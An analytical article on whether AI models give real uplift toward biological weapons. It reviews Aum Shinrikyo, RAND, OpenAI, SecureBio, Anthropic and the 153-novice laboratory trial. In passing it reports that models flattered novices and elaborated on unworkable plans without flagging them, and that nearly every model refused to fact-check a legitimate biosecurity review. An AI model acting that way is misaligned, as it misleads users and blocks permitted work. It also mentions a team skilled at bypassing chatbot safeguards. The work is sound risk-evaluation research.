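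Her chapter on the American programme is subtitled "scientific progress, operational failure", and the one on the Soviet programme "failed integration". Both governments had money and large scientific establishments, and did not have to hide from their own police. If they still struggled to get specialists to work together, a dozen people in a cult would have struggled more.

A government, though, may count a programme as a failure because the weapon is too unreliable for its armed forces. Terrorists might be content with much less. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence shows that biological weapons rarely achieve what their sponsors hope, but it doesn't show that a small group could never kill many people with one.

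She has also applied the argument to AI. In its introduction to a podcast with her, George Mason University (2024) reports that new technologies, including AI, do not remove the barrier because they create problems that require new expertise to solve. This fits specialised design software well, but it is less convincing for the AI agents that the Frontier Model Forum worries about, which barely existed in January 2024 and can run such software for the user.

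### Two lessons from the same failure

People who think the barriers are high point out that Aum had far more money, staff and time than most terrorists could get, and killed 20 people. They expect a group with less to do worse. Pandora Report's *Exploiting the Challenges to Bioweapons Development* (2016), a review of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, credits her with dispelling the idea that governments and terrorists can easily build biological weapons. On this view, a chatbot offers mainly information, which Aum already had.

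Others find the same story alarming. Aum's leaders wanted to kill on a vast scale, had the money to try and persisted after repeated failures. "It's striking that they kept coming back to this," Danzig said. Bleek argues that the biological programme failed as much through bungling as through the difficulty of the task, and that a later group might do better. Steven Bucci, then at the Heritage Foundation, wrote in Security Debrief's *A Retrospective Look at Chem Bio Terrorism* (2011) that only luck and "strange internal dynamics" had prevented worse. If a group already has the intent and the money, gaining expertise could be decisive. Danzig and colleagues lend this some support, judging that state backing, or many members with experience in biology, would have made such a group much more dangerous.

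Bucci's appeal to luck is the weakest part of the case for alarm. The flattery, paranoia and reckless orders within Aum came from the way Asahara ran the group rather than from chance, and another group that wanted to kill millions might well have a similar leader. Such groups also seem rare. After 1995, several prominent Americans predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years, but three decades later none have done so.

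The reassuring argument also has a weakness, because information is not the same as expert advice. Aum's leaders could obtain scientific literature, but an experienced colleague might have pointed out mistakes that they could not identify from reading it. The disagreement is mainly about whether AI is more like a better library or that colleague.

### Can AI replace colleagues?

An AI that could do a colleague's job would make it easier for a group to be both secretive and skilled. The group could get specialist advice and second opinions without recruiting specialists or telling outsiders about the plan. It could then stay small and avoid some of the rivalry that damaged Aum. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* focuses on individuals or very small groups who try to cause an epidemic. Without such an AI, these attackers would lack skills even more than Aum did,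 and they would have none of its money.

An ordinary uplift trial does not settle this, because it has no team of colleagues for comparison. A better test would set a long, harmless laboratory project that needs several kinds of expertise, with no outside help allowed. Participants would work alone with AI, alone without it, or in a team of specialists from different fields without it. If the people working alone with AI did nearly as well as the team, AI would have replaced much of what colleagues contribute. If they did little better than the people working alone without AI, Aum's record would remain a fair guide to what a small group can do. The project would have to last for months, since many of Aum's problems built up slowly, though it still could not reproduce the fear of arrest. The researchers should also record whether participants could work out why an attempt had failed.

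A trial's result also depends on who takes part. In the interview *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work*, the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange says the chance of success rises with expertise along an S-shaped curve, so he expects AI to help most where people already have some expertise, and less at either extreme. Aum's young science graduates, who were educated but had little relevant experience, fall roughly in the middle. A trial with complete novices, such as the one with 153 volunteers, could therefore show almost no effect and still be weak evidence about a group like Aum.

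Advice also has to be honest to be useful. Transformer reports that in exercises Google and Anthropic ran on models released by early 2026, the AI generally sped up experts' research but confused novices, partly by telling them what they wanted to hear. Aum already had this problem, because Asahara had ministers who did the same. Newer models may be better at pointing out mistakes, and some AI companies now treat a model's ability to replace expert staff as a reason for stronger safeguards.

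Even an AI that gave perfect advice would leave the physical work to people. Using it might also expose the plot, unless it was an open model, because a company that runs a commercial model can monitor how customers use it. Investigators of future plots could check whether plotters who used AI recruited fewer people than earlier groups, how much further they got, and whether their use of AI led to their detection.

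## Tests of knowledge and planning, 2024 to 2026

To do the job of the expert colleagues Aum Shinrikyo lacked, an AI would first have to give good advice. Researchers can test a model's advice on paper, by giving it exam questions or asking people to write a plan with its help. Such tests cost far less than watching somebody work in a laboratory for months, and they supply most of the published evidence on AI and biological weapons. In January 2024, two studies found that chatbots gave little or no help to people preparing an imaginary attack. But by late 2026, a leading model was scoring nearly three times as high as specialists on a difficult virology exam.

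### Planning an attack with the chatbots of 2023

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND exercise with two unnamed chatbots from summer 2023. Twelve teams of three researchers played the attackers in four fictional scenarios. The attackers ranged from a doomsday cult to a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, a second had the internet and one chatbot, and a third had the internet and the other chatbot. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours of work per member.

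Four experts in biology and four in security marked each plan from 1 to 9 for feasibility in their own field. RAND combined the biology and security marks by multiplying them and taking the square root. This method makes sense because an attack has to be feasible in both fields, and it penalizes a plan that is weak in one. A plan with 9 for security and 1 for biology scored 3, whereas an ordinary average would have given it 5.

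The internet-only teams averaged 3.52 and the teams with a chatbot 3.30. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if the chatbots made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64 per cent of the time. The experts found none of the plans satisfactory.

The exercise compared only four plans with eight, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The published statistics imply a margin of error of about one point, so the chatbots might have lowered the average by as much as 1.2 points or raised it by as much as 0.8. A team's members seemed to matter more than its tools. RAND added two teams who had a chatbot but knew little about biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last of all 15. Another extra team, skilled at getting past chatbots' safeguards, scored highest with 5.24. Judging by its chat logs, its biology mark came from careful reading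 of scientific papers and hardly at all from the chatbot. Its plan also did not go through the panel discussion, which lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

One of the chatbots refused so many questions that its teams went back to searching the web. The result therefore applies to two products with their safeguards on, and is weaker evidence of what the underlying models knew. A team using the other chatbot reported getting the information it needed, but received the lowest score of the twelve.

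Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought RAND went too far in announcing that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by terrorists, because the teams in the study had only written plans. The claims in the report itself are more careful. According to the report, the study did not measure how far the chatbots of 2023 were from being useful, and later models would need watching.

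### OpenAI's study and the argument over "not significant"

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested 100 individuals: 50 with doctorates in biology and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group could also use OpenAI's GPT-4 model. Each participant did five research tasks, one for each stage of preparing a biological threat. The tasks concerned unrelated processes so that nobody could put the answers together. Graders marked the answers out of 10 without knowing which participants had used the model.

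Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and reported that it was not statistically significant. The experts had a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions, whereas the students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time struggling with its safeguards, so the experts' larger gain does not show that expertise makes AI more useful.

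The argument that followed was about statistics. Someone who runs many tests will probably get a few statistically significant results by chance. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold for significance by the number of tests. With ten tests, a result needs a p-value below 0.005 instead of 0.05. OpenAI compared the groups separately on every measure and every task, applied the correction, and found no significant differences. It acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if tested by itself.

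Gary Marcus, a psychologist and emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the real finding was in the footnote. He said the correction is meant for researchers who search through data without a clear hypothesis, whereas OpenAI had an obvious one, that the model makes people more accurate. He pointed out that on all five tasks, more experts reached a score of 8 with GPT-4 than without it. If each task were a coin toss, GPT-4 would come out ahead on all five only once in 32 times.

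Marcus is right about the main test. A study of whether a model improves accuracy should test that question directly, and this one did find a difference. OpenAI's own reasoning supports him. It says that in safety testing a missed danger may do far more harm than a false alarm, and the Bonferroni correction makes missed dangers more likely. His other arguments are weaker. The results on the five tasks are not independent, because the same 50 experts did all of them, and a few unusually able people in one group could have raised its results on every task. The fourfold increase he cites on one task, where the number of experts who reached 8 rose from 1 in 25 to 4 in 25, is also weak evidence. If those five successes had fallen at random between the two groups, a split at least this favourable to the AI group would occur about one time in six.

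GPT-4 without its safeguards probably helped experts write somewhat better answers, but it is much harder to say how dangerous that was. OpenAI admitted that it did not know what size of increase should cause concern. Some of the gain may also have come from fuller write-ups, because a model writes down every detail it has while people leave out things they have found. The marking also made the scores harder to interpret. Walsh explains that participants who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, so someone who made one early mistake could score about the same as someone who knew nothing.

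OpenAI also found that dangerous information was easier to find online than it had expected, yet bioterrorism has always been rare. It concluded that laboratory access or relevant scientific expertise was more likely to be the bottleneck than information.

### A harder exam

Critics of AI exams had long objected that textbook questions do not resemble laboratory work. The biosecurity group SecureBio designed the Virology Capabilities Test to address this objection. According to Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, its questions cover troubleshooting in complex virology experiments, often include images, and draw on practical knowledge that should not be available online. They considered the test much more informative about real danger than the other two exams that AI companies used most.

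Virologists with internet access averaged only about 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities. That score is better than it sounds, because each question lists four to ten statements and an answer counts only if it identifies every correct one. Someone guessing at random on a question with six statements would be right once in 64 attempts on average.

In 2025, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 per cent of the expert virologists who took the same test, even within their specialities. That result is relative to the experts' scores, so a model can beat nearly all of them and still get many of the questions wrong.

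Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) then tested how much such models help people who are not biologists, in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. "In silico" means that all the work was done on computers. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes with the internet alone. Another 47, who had studied science or engineering and could program, worked on long computing tasks, usually one each. Participants with AI could use several leading models of 2025 and compare their answers. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

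The paper's main result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those without (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). That number is an odds ratio, which compares how many right answers each group gave for each wrong one. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, a roughly 3.5-fold increase, though novices with AI were still wrong about four times out of five. The increase is far larger than any in the 2024 studies, and much too large to be due to chance. However, the evidence from the written exams comes from only ten people.

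The novices with AI outscored the experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 28 per cent and the experts 22 per cent. The experts may have been at a disadvantage because they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. On the fourth test, in molecular biology, the experts scored 33 per cent and the novices 25 per cent.

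The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On the molecular biology test, AI alone scored 49 per cent, almost twice the score of novices using it. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, novices with AI scored 28 per cent, higher than the best model alone at 21 per cent. A model can answer exam questions alone, but an attacker's laboratory work still needs somebody to carry out the model's instructions and notice when something looks wrong.

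The study also offers some evidence on whether AI is more like a better library or an experienced colleague. Answers written with AI showed the correction of a major error 37 percentage points more often than answers written without it. The researchers suggest that this explains the improvement better than the extra information does, which would make AI more like a colleague who spots mistakes. But the estimate came from an AI that analysed the participants' writing, and its uncertainty range is 6 to 67 points. The result of a long virology task suggests the opposite. The researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper, and novices with AI did no better than those without it. If AI would otherwise have helped mainly by finding that paper, its role would have been that of a library.

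Participants were also far too sure of themselves. When they said they were 100 per cent confident, novices with AI scored about 45 per cent and those without it scored about 35 per cent. AI therefore improved people's judgement of their own answers, but they were still certain of many wrong ones. In a project with many steps, a confident mistake could ruin months of work before anyone discovered it.

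About 90 per cent of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. This finding may already be out of date. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, which announces a review of how benchmark scores relate to real danger, Turner (2026) says he tried to have AI agents check the review's facts, but nearly every model refused because of the subject. This is only one case, but it suggests that some safeguards had become strict enough to obstruct legitimate work.

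### Biologists with a stronger model

People with biology doctorates are closer to the actors who worry specialists most. Anthropic ran two trials with such people for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview (2026). A system card is a company's report on its tests of a model at release. The participants had no background in biological weapons or biodefence, and those who used Mythos Preview had a version without its safeguards.

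In the first trial, participants had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for a difficult piece of virology that scientists had already published. Graders checked for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 biologists who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, and Anthropic reports that their work was significantly better than that of six biologists with only the internet. Ten people who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. No participant wrote a complete procedure, and the best attempts had two critical errors. Anthropic had decided beforehand that an average below 1.8 would be notable.

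The averages make the progress look more useful to an attacker than it was. One critical error is enough to make a procedure fail, so a procedure with four errors fails just as one with seven does. The lower number matters mainly because it shows improvement, and because four mistakes may be easier to find than seven. The groups were also small. People who used Claude Opus 4.5, an even older model, averaged 5.6 critical errors, fewer than the group that used its successor. They could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three, so the difference may have little to do with the models.

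Anthropic also had Mythos Preview do the task alone five times. It averaged 4.0 critical errors, about as many as the biologists who used it, so a doctorate in biology added little to what the model could write by itself.

In the second, more open-ended trial, ten biologists had up to 16 hours with the model to produce a detailed plan for a biological catastrophe. Anthropic mentions no control group, so the trial measured how good the plans were but not how much the AI improved them. The outside experts who graded the plans found none that both benefited greatly from the model's help and was likely to succeed. They thought the results were similar to those of earlier models.

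Some participants proposed ideas that could not work, and the model elaborated on them without indicating that they were unworkable. Anthropic reports that experts could consistently construct largely feasible scenarios, so the task was possible. Participants lacked the judgement to tell a workable approach from an unworkable one, and neither the model nor a doctorate in biology supplied it.

More than a dozen specialists then questioned the model. Their median rating was that it saved an expert meaningful time. Two biologists rated it equal to a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it the top rating, which meant it offered the rare insights of a world-leading expert. Several noticed that it helped most in the areas they knew least about. One warned that this might be an illusion, since people have trouble spotting mistakes outside their own field. The warning applies more strongly to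 novices, who are always working outside their own field.

Together, the trials suggest that the strongest model of early 2026 was very good at gathering and combining published knowledge but much less reliable as a critic. It would have given a group like Aum better and faster access to that knowledge, but the group could not yet have relied on it to identify a bad plan.

### When a test stops being informative

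SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest leading model, before its release in November 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the model scored about 61 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test. It did equally well on a revised version with fewer shortcuts, so it was unlikely to be merely exploiting the way the questions are written. The table compares this result with earlier ones.

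| Who answered the Virology Capabilities Test | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with the internet alone | 5% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Experts | 22% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Novices with AI models of 2025 | 28% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 61% | SecureBio |

The test conditions differed. SecureBio left out questions that the model refused to answer, and Anthropic reported the best score from several model versions, some without safeguards. Both figures therefore measure the models' knowledge, which can exceed what a customer could get from them.

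Scores are also rising more slowly, at least on this exam. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three points higher than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It did slightly better on a test about human pathogens but worse on two others, on molecular biology and highly specialised biological knowledge. SecureBio saw no distinct leap in biological ability. The model was impressive on longer tasks. When a version without safeguards was asked to rebuild published biological AI tools from the scientific papers that describe them, its tools matched or beat the originals in some cases.

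Researchers call an exam saturated when the leading models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. Ho and Berg found in June 2025 that most public multiple-choice tests of dangerous biological knowledge were saturated, including two of the three that companies used most. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview omits the tests that an earlier model had already saturated. The Virology Capabilities Test is not yet saturated, so researchers can still use it to compare models' knowledge of virology. But Anthropic's threshold for a notable score on it is the experts' average of 22 per cent, which leading models have exceeded since 2025, so passing it no longer distinguishes a new model from earlier leading ones.

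A pass becomes weaker evidence of danger as more harmless models pass. Suppose, using invented figures, that one model in ten is dangerous, that every dangerous model passes a certain exam, and that a fifth of the harmless ones pass too. A pass then raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 10 per cent to about 36 per cent. If 95 per cent of harmless models pass a few years later, a pass raises that probability only to 10.5 per cent. At both dates, a model that fails is harmless, because every dangerous one would have passed.

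Like Karnofsky, Ho and Berg find written tests informative mainly when a model fails them, and they call strong scores highly ambiguous. A poor score is reassuring only if the testers did everything they could to get the model's best performance. A model that refuses to answer, or has too little time or computing power, may score below its actual ability. RAND's chatbot users ran into such refusals in 2023.

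A high score does not show whether a person could carry out the work, get access to a laboratory and avoid detection, and sceptics rely on these points. Ho and Berg think sceptics may give them too much weight. Virologists do not treat manual skill as clearly more important than other obstacles, and many people already have access to suitable laboratories. Some tacit knowledge can be put into words when someone asks the right question, and the Virology Capabilities Test examines that kind. Ho and Berg concluded in 2025 that the tests did not provide strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but could not rule it out.

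Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, conclude that existing models can guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. RAND published this paper less than two years after its own teams had found no benefit from a chatbot. Both findings can be correct, because the models had improved greatly in between and the two studies measured different things. The newer conclusion is convincing only as a claim about the guidance, not about whether people could follow it. Brent and McKelvey want better tests, built around the main things an attacker would have to get right.

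Because the older exams are saturated, testing relies more on trials in which specialists judge a model's advice, which are slow, expensive and subjective. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), an outside assessment of how Anthropic tested a later model for chemical and biological (CB) risks, agrees with the company that the model probably could not replace the rare expertise behind a new kind of weapon. But it points out that this judgement may rest on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. It also estimates that human competitors in one automated design test had between two and ten times the resources that Anthropic allowed the model, so the score may understate the model's ability. The review calls for new automated tests of whatever still holds attackers back, but practical skill will be difficult to test on a computer.

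## The laboratory trial with 153 novices

Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested the practical skills of 153 beginners in the summer of 2025. They had eight weeks to work through a series of biology tasks in a laboratory without a teacher. About half could use AI and the rest had only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported that 5.2 per cent of the AI group completed the main tasks, against 6.6 per cent of the internet group.

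*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that people drew opposite conclusions from these numbers. Some took the result to confirm that a lack of tacit knowledge keeps beginners from doing complex biology, while others thought it showed only that the models of mid-2025 were too weak to help.

### How the trial worked

The team advertised around Boston for adults with no more than two weeks of relevant hands-on laboratory experience. Most participants were undergraduates. Half studied a biological science and about a third another scientific or technical subject. They knew more biology than the general public, so they were closer to the college-educated person in Karnofsky's first tripwire than to "anyone".

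An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. The AI group could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without safety classifiers, which are filters that detect and block dangerous requests. The team blocked AI tools on the internet group's devices, including the AI summaries in search engines. Four people in that group admitted using AI occasionally to study, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

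The trial offered 39 four-hour sessions, 156 hours in all. The tasks were harmless stand-ins for stages of the laboratory work needed to make a virus. They consisted of a warm-up in handling liquids, three core tasks (growing, assembly and production) and an extra task in measurement. Participants received a goal for each task and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions beyond safety training. They had to work out the method themselves and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

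Participants knew whether they had access to AI, but the people judging their work did not know which group it came from. Two coordinators collected the samples and mixed those from both groups before assessment. The team registered its main measure before the trial began. It later lowered the pass mark for the production task, but before learning who was in which group.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include companies with models in the trial, provided part of the funding. It had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design. Blind judging and advance registration also made it hard for a funder's interests to affect the result.

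### Nine successes

The main measure was success at all three core tasks, because failure at any of them would stop the whole process. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group succeeded, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.759).

The risk ratio, the AI group's success rate divided by the internet group's, was 0.79. Its 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true values compatible with the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. AI might therefore have cut a novice's chance of finishing by about three-quarters, multiplied it by more than two and a half, or had any effect in between.

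The range is so wide because only nine participants succeeded. AI would have appeared to double the success rate if they had split six to three in favour of the AI group, and to cut it by almost three-quarters if they had split seven to two the other way. Nine coin tosses produce a split of six to three or more uneven about half the time. The other 144 participants add little to this comparison because it counts all of them as failures, whether they dropped out early or failed at the last step.

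A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. The team had planned for 90 per cent power, assuming that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would succeed. Those assumptions were too high, as were the forecasts that Parry, Williams and colleagues collected in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about 36 per cent power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, and 73 per cent to detect a tripling. It would have missed a real doubling nearly two times in three. It would have needed roughly 350 people in each group for 90 per cent power to detect a rise in the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent.

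This is why "no significant difference" does not mean "no effect". Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking what any AI safety test measured and which claims that supports. The nine successes are good evidence against a very large effect, such as a fivefold increase in success, but poor evidence against a doubling, which could matter a great deal if many people tried. The result is more reassuring in absolute terms, because most novices would still fail even at the top of the interval, where AI would raise a success rate of 6.6 per cent to about 17 per cent.

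### Progress short of finishing

The results for individual tasks look better for AI.

| Task | Success with AI | Success with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up in handling liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Growing (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembly (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The growing task came closest, with a p-value of 0.059, and the AI group finished it about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap on this task widened to 80 per cent against 63 per cent and became significant. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the team tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests, and because the people who kept attending are no longer a purely random selection.

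Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each. The AI group was ahead on every step except the last one of the assembly task. (Active Site's own summary of the trial gives 16 steps out of 17.) This is weaker evidence than 22 separate tests would provide, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so an early lead carries forward. The pattern still suggests that AI helped people start the tasks and get further through them, even though it did not get more of them to the end.

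The team combined all five tasks in a statistical model that uses results on one task to inform the estimates for the others and allows for differences in people's laboratory skill. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. This means that, under the model, the true multiplier has a 95 per cent probability of lying in that range. The interval for the main result has the same upper end by coincidence. Under the model, there is about an 86 per cent chance that AI helps at all.

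The team chose this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than the planned analysis. But it uses far more data than the nine successes. A modest benefit is the most likely explanation of all the results, and a large benefit is unlikely for these models and users.

### What stopped the novices

AI seemed to help most with the growing task, which is surprising if tacit knowledge is the barrier. The task requires clean technique and the ability to judge by eye whether the material is healthy, and people traditionally learn both skills from a mentor. But more than half the internet group succeeded without one. Hong and colleagues say this challenges the assumption that such skills are hard to learn alone.

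Video may be part of the explanation, since it can show what is hard to describe. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between the second week and the eighth, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The two groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so the AI users' disappointment probably had more to do with the models than with the difficulty of the work.

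Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn against treating inexperience as a security measure because, in their view, the simplest forms of misuse need only foundational skills. Their article draws on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience at SecureBio, but it is expert opinion, not measurement. The trial partly supports them, since many beginners can learn one basic technique from videos in a few weeks, but very few learned everything the core tasks required.

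In the assembly task, AI often gave wrong answers about which materials and method to use, although it should have been good at this part because a person can do it entirely on a computer. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups' requests were correct about equally often.

Rodriguez and colleagues, a team from SecureBio and RAND, re-examined the participants' chats and notebooks to find out how much this had affected the results. The original analysis recorded 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the right materials, and only 12 of them completed the task. But many of the 56 had asked for several materials, only some of which were right, so the count made it look as if poor technique had stopped more people than it had. In their last attempts, 27 people used a wrong combination and four more used the wrong method.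 Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of these, or 41 per cent, succeeded.

Wrong advice was evidently a bigger obstacle than the original figures suggested. Practical work was still a serious obstacle, since 17 people failed even with a workable plan. The 41 per cent figure may overstate how well the others would have done with a workable plan, because the people who chose correctly may have been generally more capable.

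### How far the result extends

The most common objection is that the trial tested old models. Participants started with the leading models of June 2025 and received two newer ones partway through. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and handle badly worded questions better. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If all 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had used a workable plan, and 41 per cent of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the assembly task instead of 12. That would be 32 per cent of the AI group, against 18 per cent of the internet group. Most of those 25 would still have had to complete the production task, which 82 per cent of the AI group did not complete.

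The participants also had little practice in using AI. They had four hours of training beforehand, and 40 per cent of those with AI never uploaded a picture, although a photograph might have helped a model to diagnose a problem. People who used AI more were not noticeably more successful at the growing task, but this does not rule out a benefit from practice, because people who are struggling may ask more questions. An attacker with a year to prepare could become much better at using AI than a student with eight weeks.

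Other features of the trial made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. The laboratory was already stocked, so participants did not have to obtain materials and equipment. The core tasks were separate, partly simplified exercises, and nobody had to combine them into one project. The success rate of 5 or 6 per cent is therefore not an estimate of how often a novice would succeed alone. The effect of these features on the measured uplift is less clear. AI might help novices set up a laboratory, and the trial would have missed that contribution. Participants also had to stop after 156 hours and could not study at home, restrictions that an attacker would not face.

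A more serious limitation is that the trial tested only novices. A trained biologist can recognise a bad answer and knows what to ask next, so the same model could help a biologist more than a beginner. Ability also seems to have varied a great deal among the novices. Nine people completed all three core tasks, whereas only about four would have done so if success at the assembly task had been unrelated to success at the production task. This suggests that the same few people tended to do well at everything. In the internet group, people who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at the growing task. The average result for 153 people is a poor guide to how the most capable one or two per cent would perform, and those people would be the most dangerous if they meant harm.

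No published hands-on trial appears to compare trained biologists with and without AI. Such a trial is hard to design because experts differ so much in what they already know that two small groups could easily be unequal by chance. The closest is a test that OpenAI ran in 2025 with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up. Over several rounds of real experiments, GPT-5 revised a standard laboratory procedure and made it 79 times as efficient. This is good evidence that a model's ideas can improve laboratory work, but it does not measure how much better scientists would do with the model than without it.

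### A smaller trial at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which like Livermore designs American nuclear weapons, had already tried something similar with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports that five of them used the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, while the other five used only the internet. The task was a common, harmless laboratory procedure that took about three days. Three of the five people with AI succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

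This threefold difference is weak evidence, because if the four successes had been split between the groups at random, the AI group would have had at least three of them about one time in four. After a second attempt, four people in the AI group had succeeded. The paper gives a total of three successes for the internet group but describes only two. Specialists also helped anyone who got stuck, so the internet group did better than it would have without them.

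The pilot is more useful for what the researchers saw. In preparatory sessions, they used a version of ChatGPT that could speak and process video, and it repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Such an error may delay a beginner much longer than a specialist, who would recognize it at once. People also found the video and audio distracting and went back to written instructions. The study itself used o1, which seemed to solve the red-button problem, although its long answers slowed people down.

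The Los Alamos task was too easy, and a trial cannot detect much benefit from AI if most people succeed without it. Active Site's core tasks were so hard that hardly anyone in either group finished them. The Los Alamos researchers recommend dividing the work into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one. But in Active Site's trial, people had to succeed at the growing task before they could start the production task, so it is hard to tell whether AI helped with production itself or only gave more people the chance to try it.

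Chan and colleagues reasonably call the evidence on laboratory tasks mixed, but the larger of the two trials should count for more. It had fifteen times as many participants, and its staff gave them no technical help.

### Cost, staff and timing

Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site study, published five lessons from it through METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The trial cost $1.9 million, about $12,400 per participant, but Righetti doesn't think cost is the main obstacle to running more trials. He estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and that LAB-Bench, another biology test, cost $2.9 million, and leading models overtake such tests within months. He considers good staff harder to find than money, especially people who can run a trial day to day. Four people worked on this one full-time for more than a year.

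Timing is a bigger problem. Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, but the trial's laboratory sessions alone took eight weeks. Four leading models came out during the trial. Righetti suggests running a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, to check whether the quicker tests used at each release are accurate. As he acknowledges, this works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after a worrying result, so it would not work for open models.

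Righetti also points out that the trial directly tested only one threat model, a novice using AI to do laboratory work they otherwise couldn't. He considers studies of expert teams essential but much harder to run, since researchers would have to recruit the experts, decide what counts as success in new research and supervise the work more closely. In the meantime, he thinks the novice trial is informative about other threats because models that do well in one area of biology tend to do well in others. That inference is reasonable for the models' knowledge but less convincing for uplift, which also depends on what the user can do.

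His fourth lesson is that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate what AI would do in the real world, so they should not replace other evidence. Finally, he wants companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed, because good ones take months to build. This seems right, since a company that waited for this trial's results would have received them in February 2026, and they covered models from the previous summer.

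### What has changed since mid-2025

Newer models give better advice, but they still struggle to choose the next step in laboratory work. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI agents the records of 20 real research projects up to a decision point, asked them to choose the next step, and graded each choice against 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory had actually decided. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the criteria. They interpreted earlier results well but rarely chose the right next experiment. When given a one-sentence hint, they often showed that they had the necessary knowledge. An experienced scientist could supply such a hint but a novice usually could not, which is another reason to expect AI to help experts more.

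Benchmarks are also moving closer to everyday laboratory work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks that require agents to interpret raw experimental data. Older tests often used charts and images that scientists had selected for publication, which left out much of the ambiguity and failure that the novices in Boston faced. The new tasks still test the agent alone and do not measure whether it can guide a beginner. Working scientists seem to have had an experience similar to that of the novices. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a September 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

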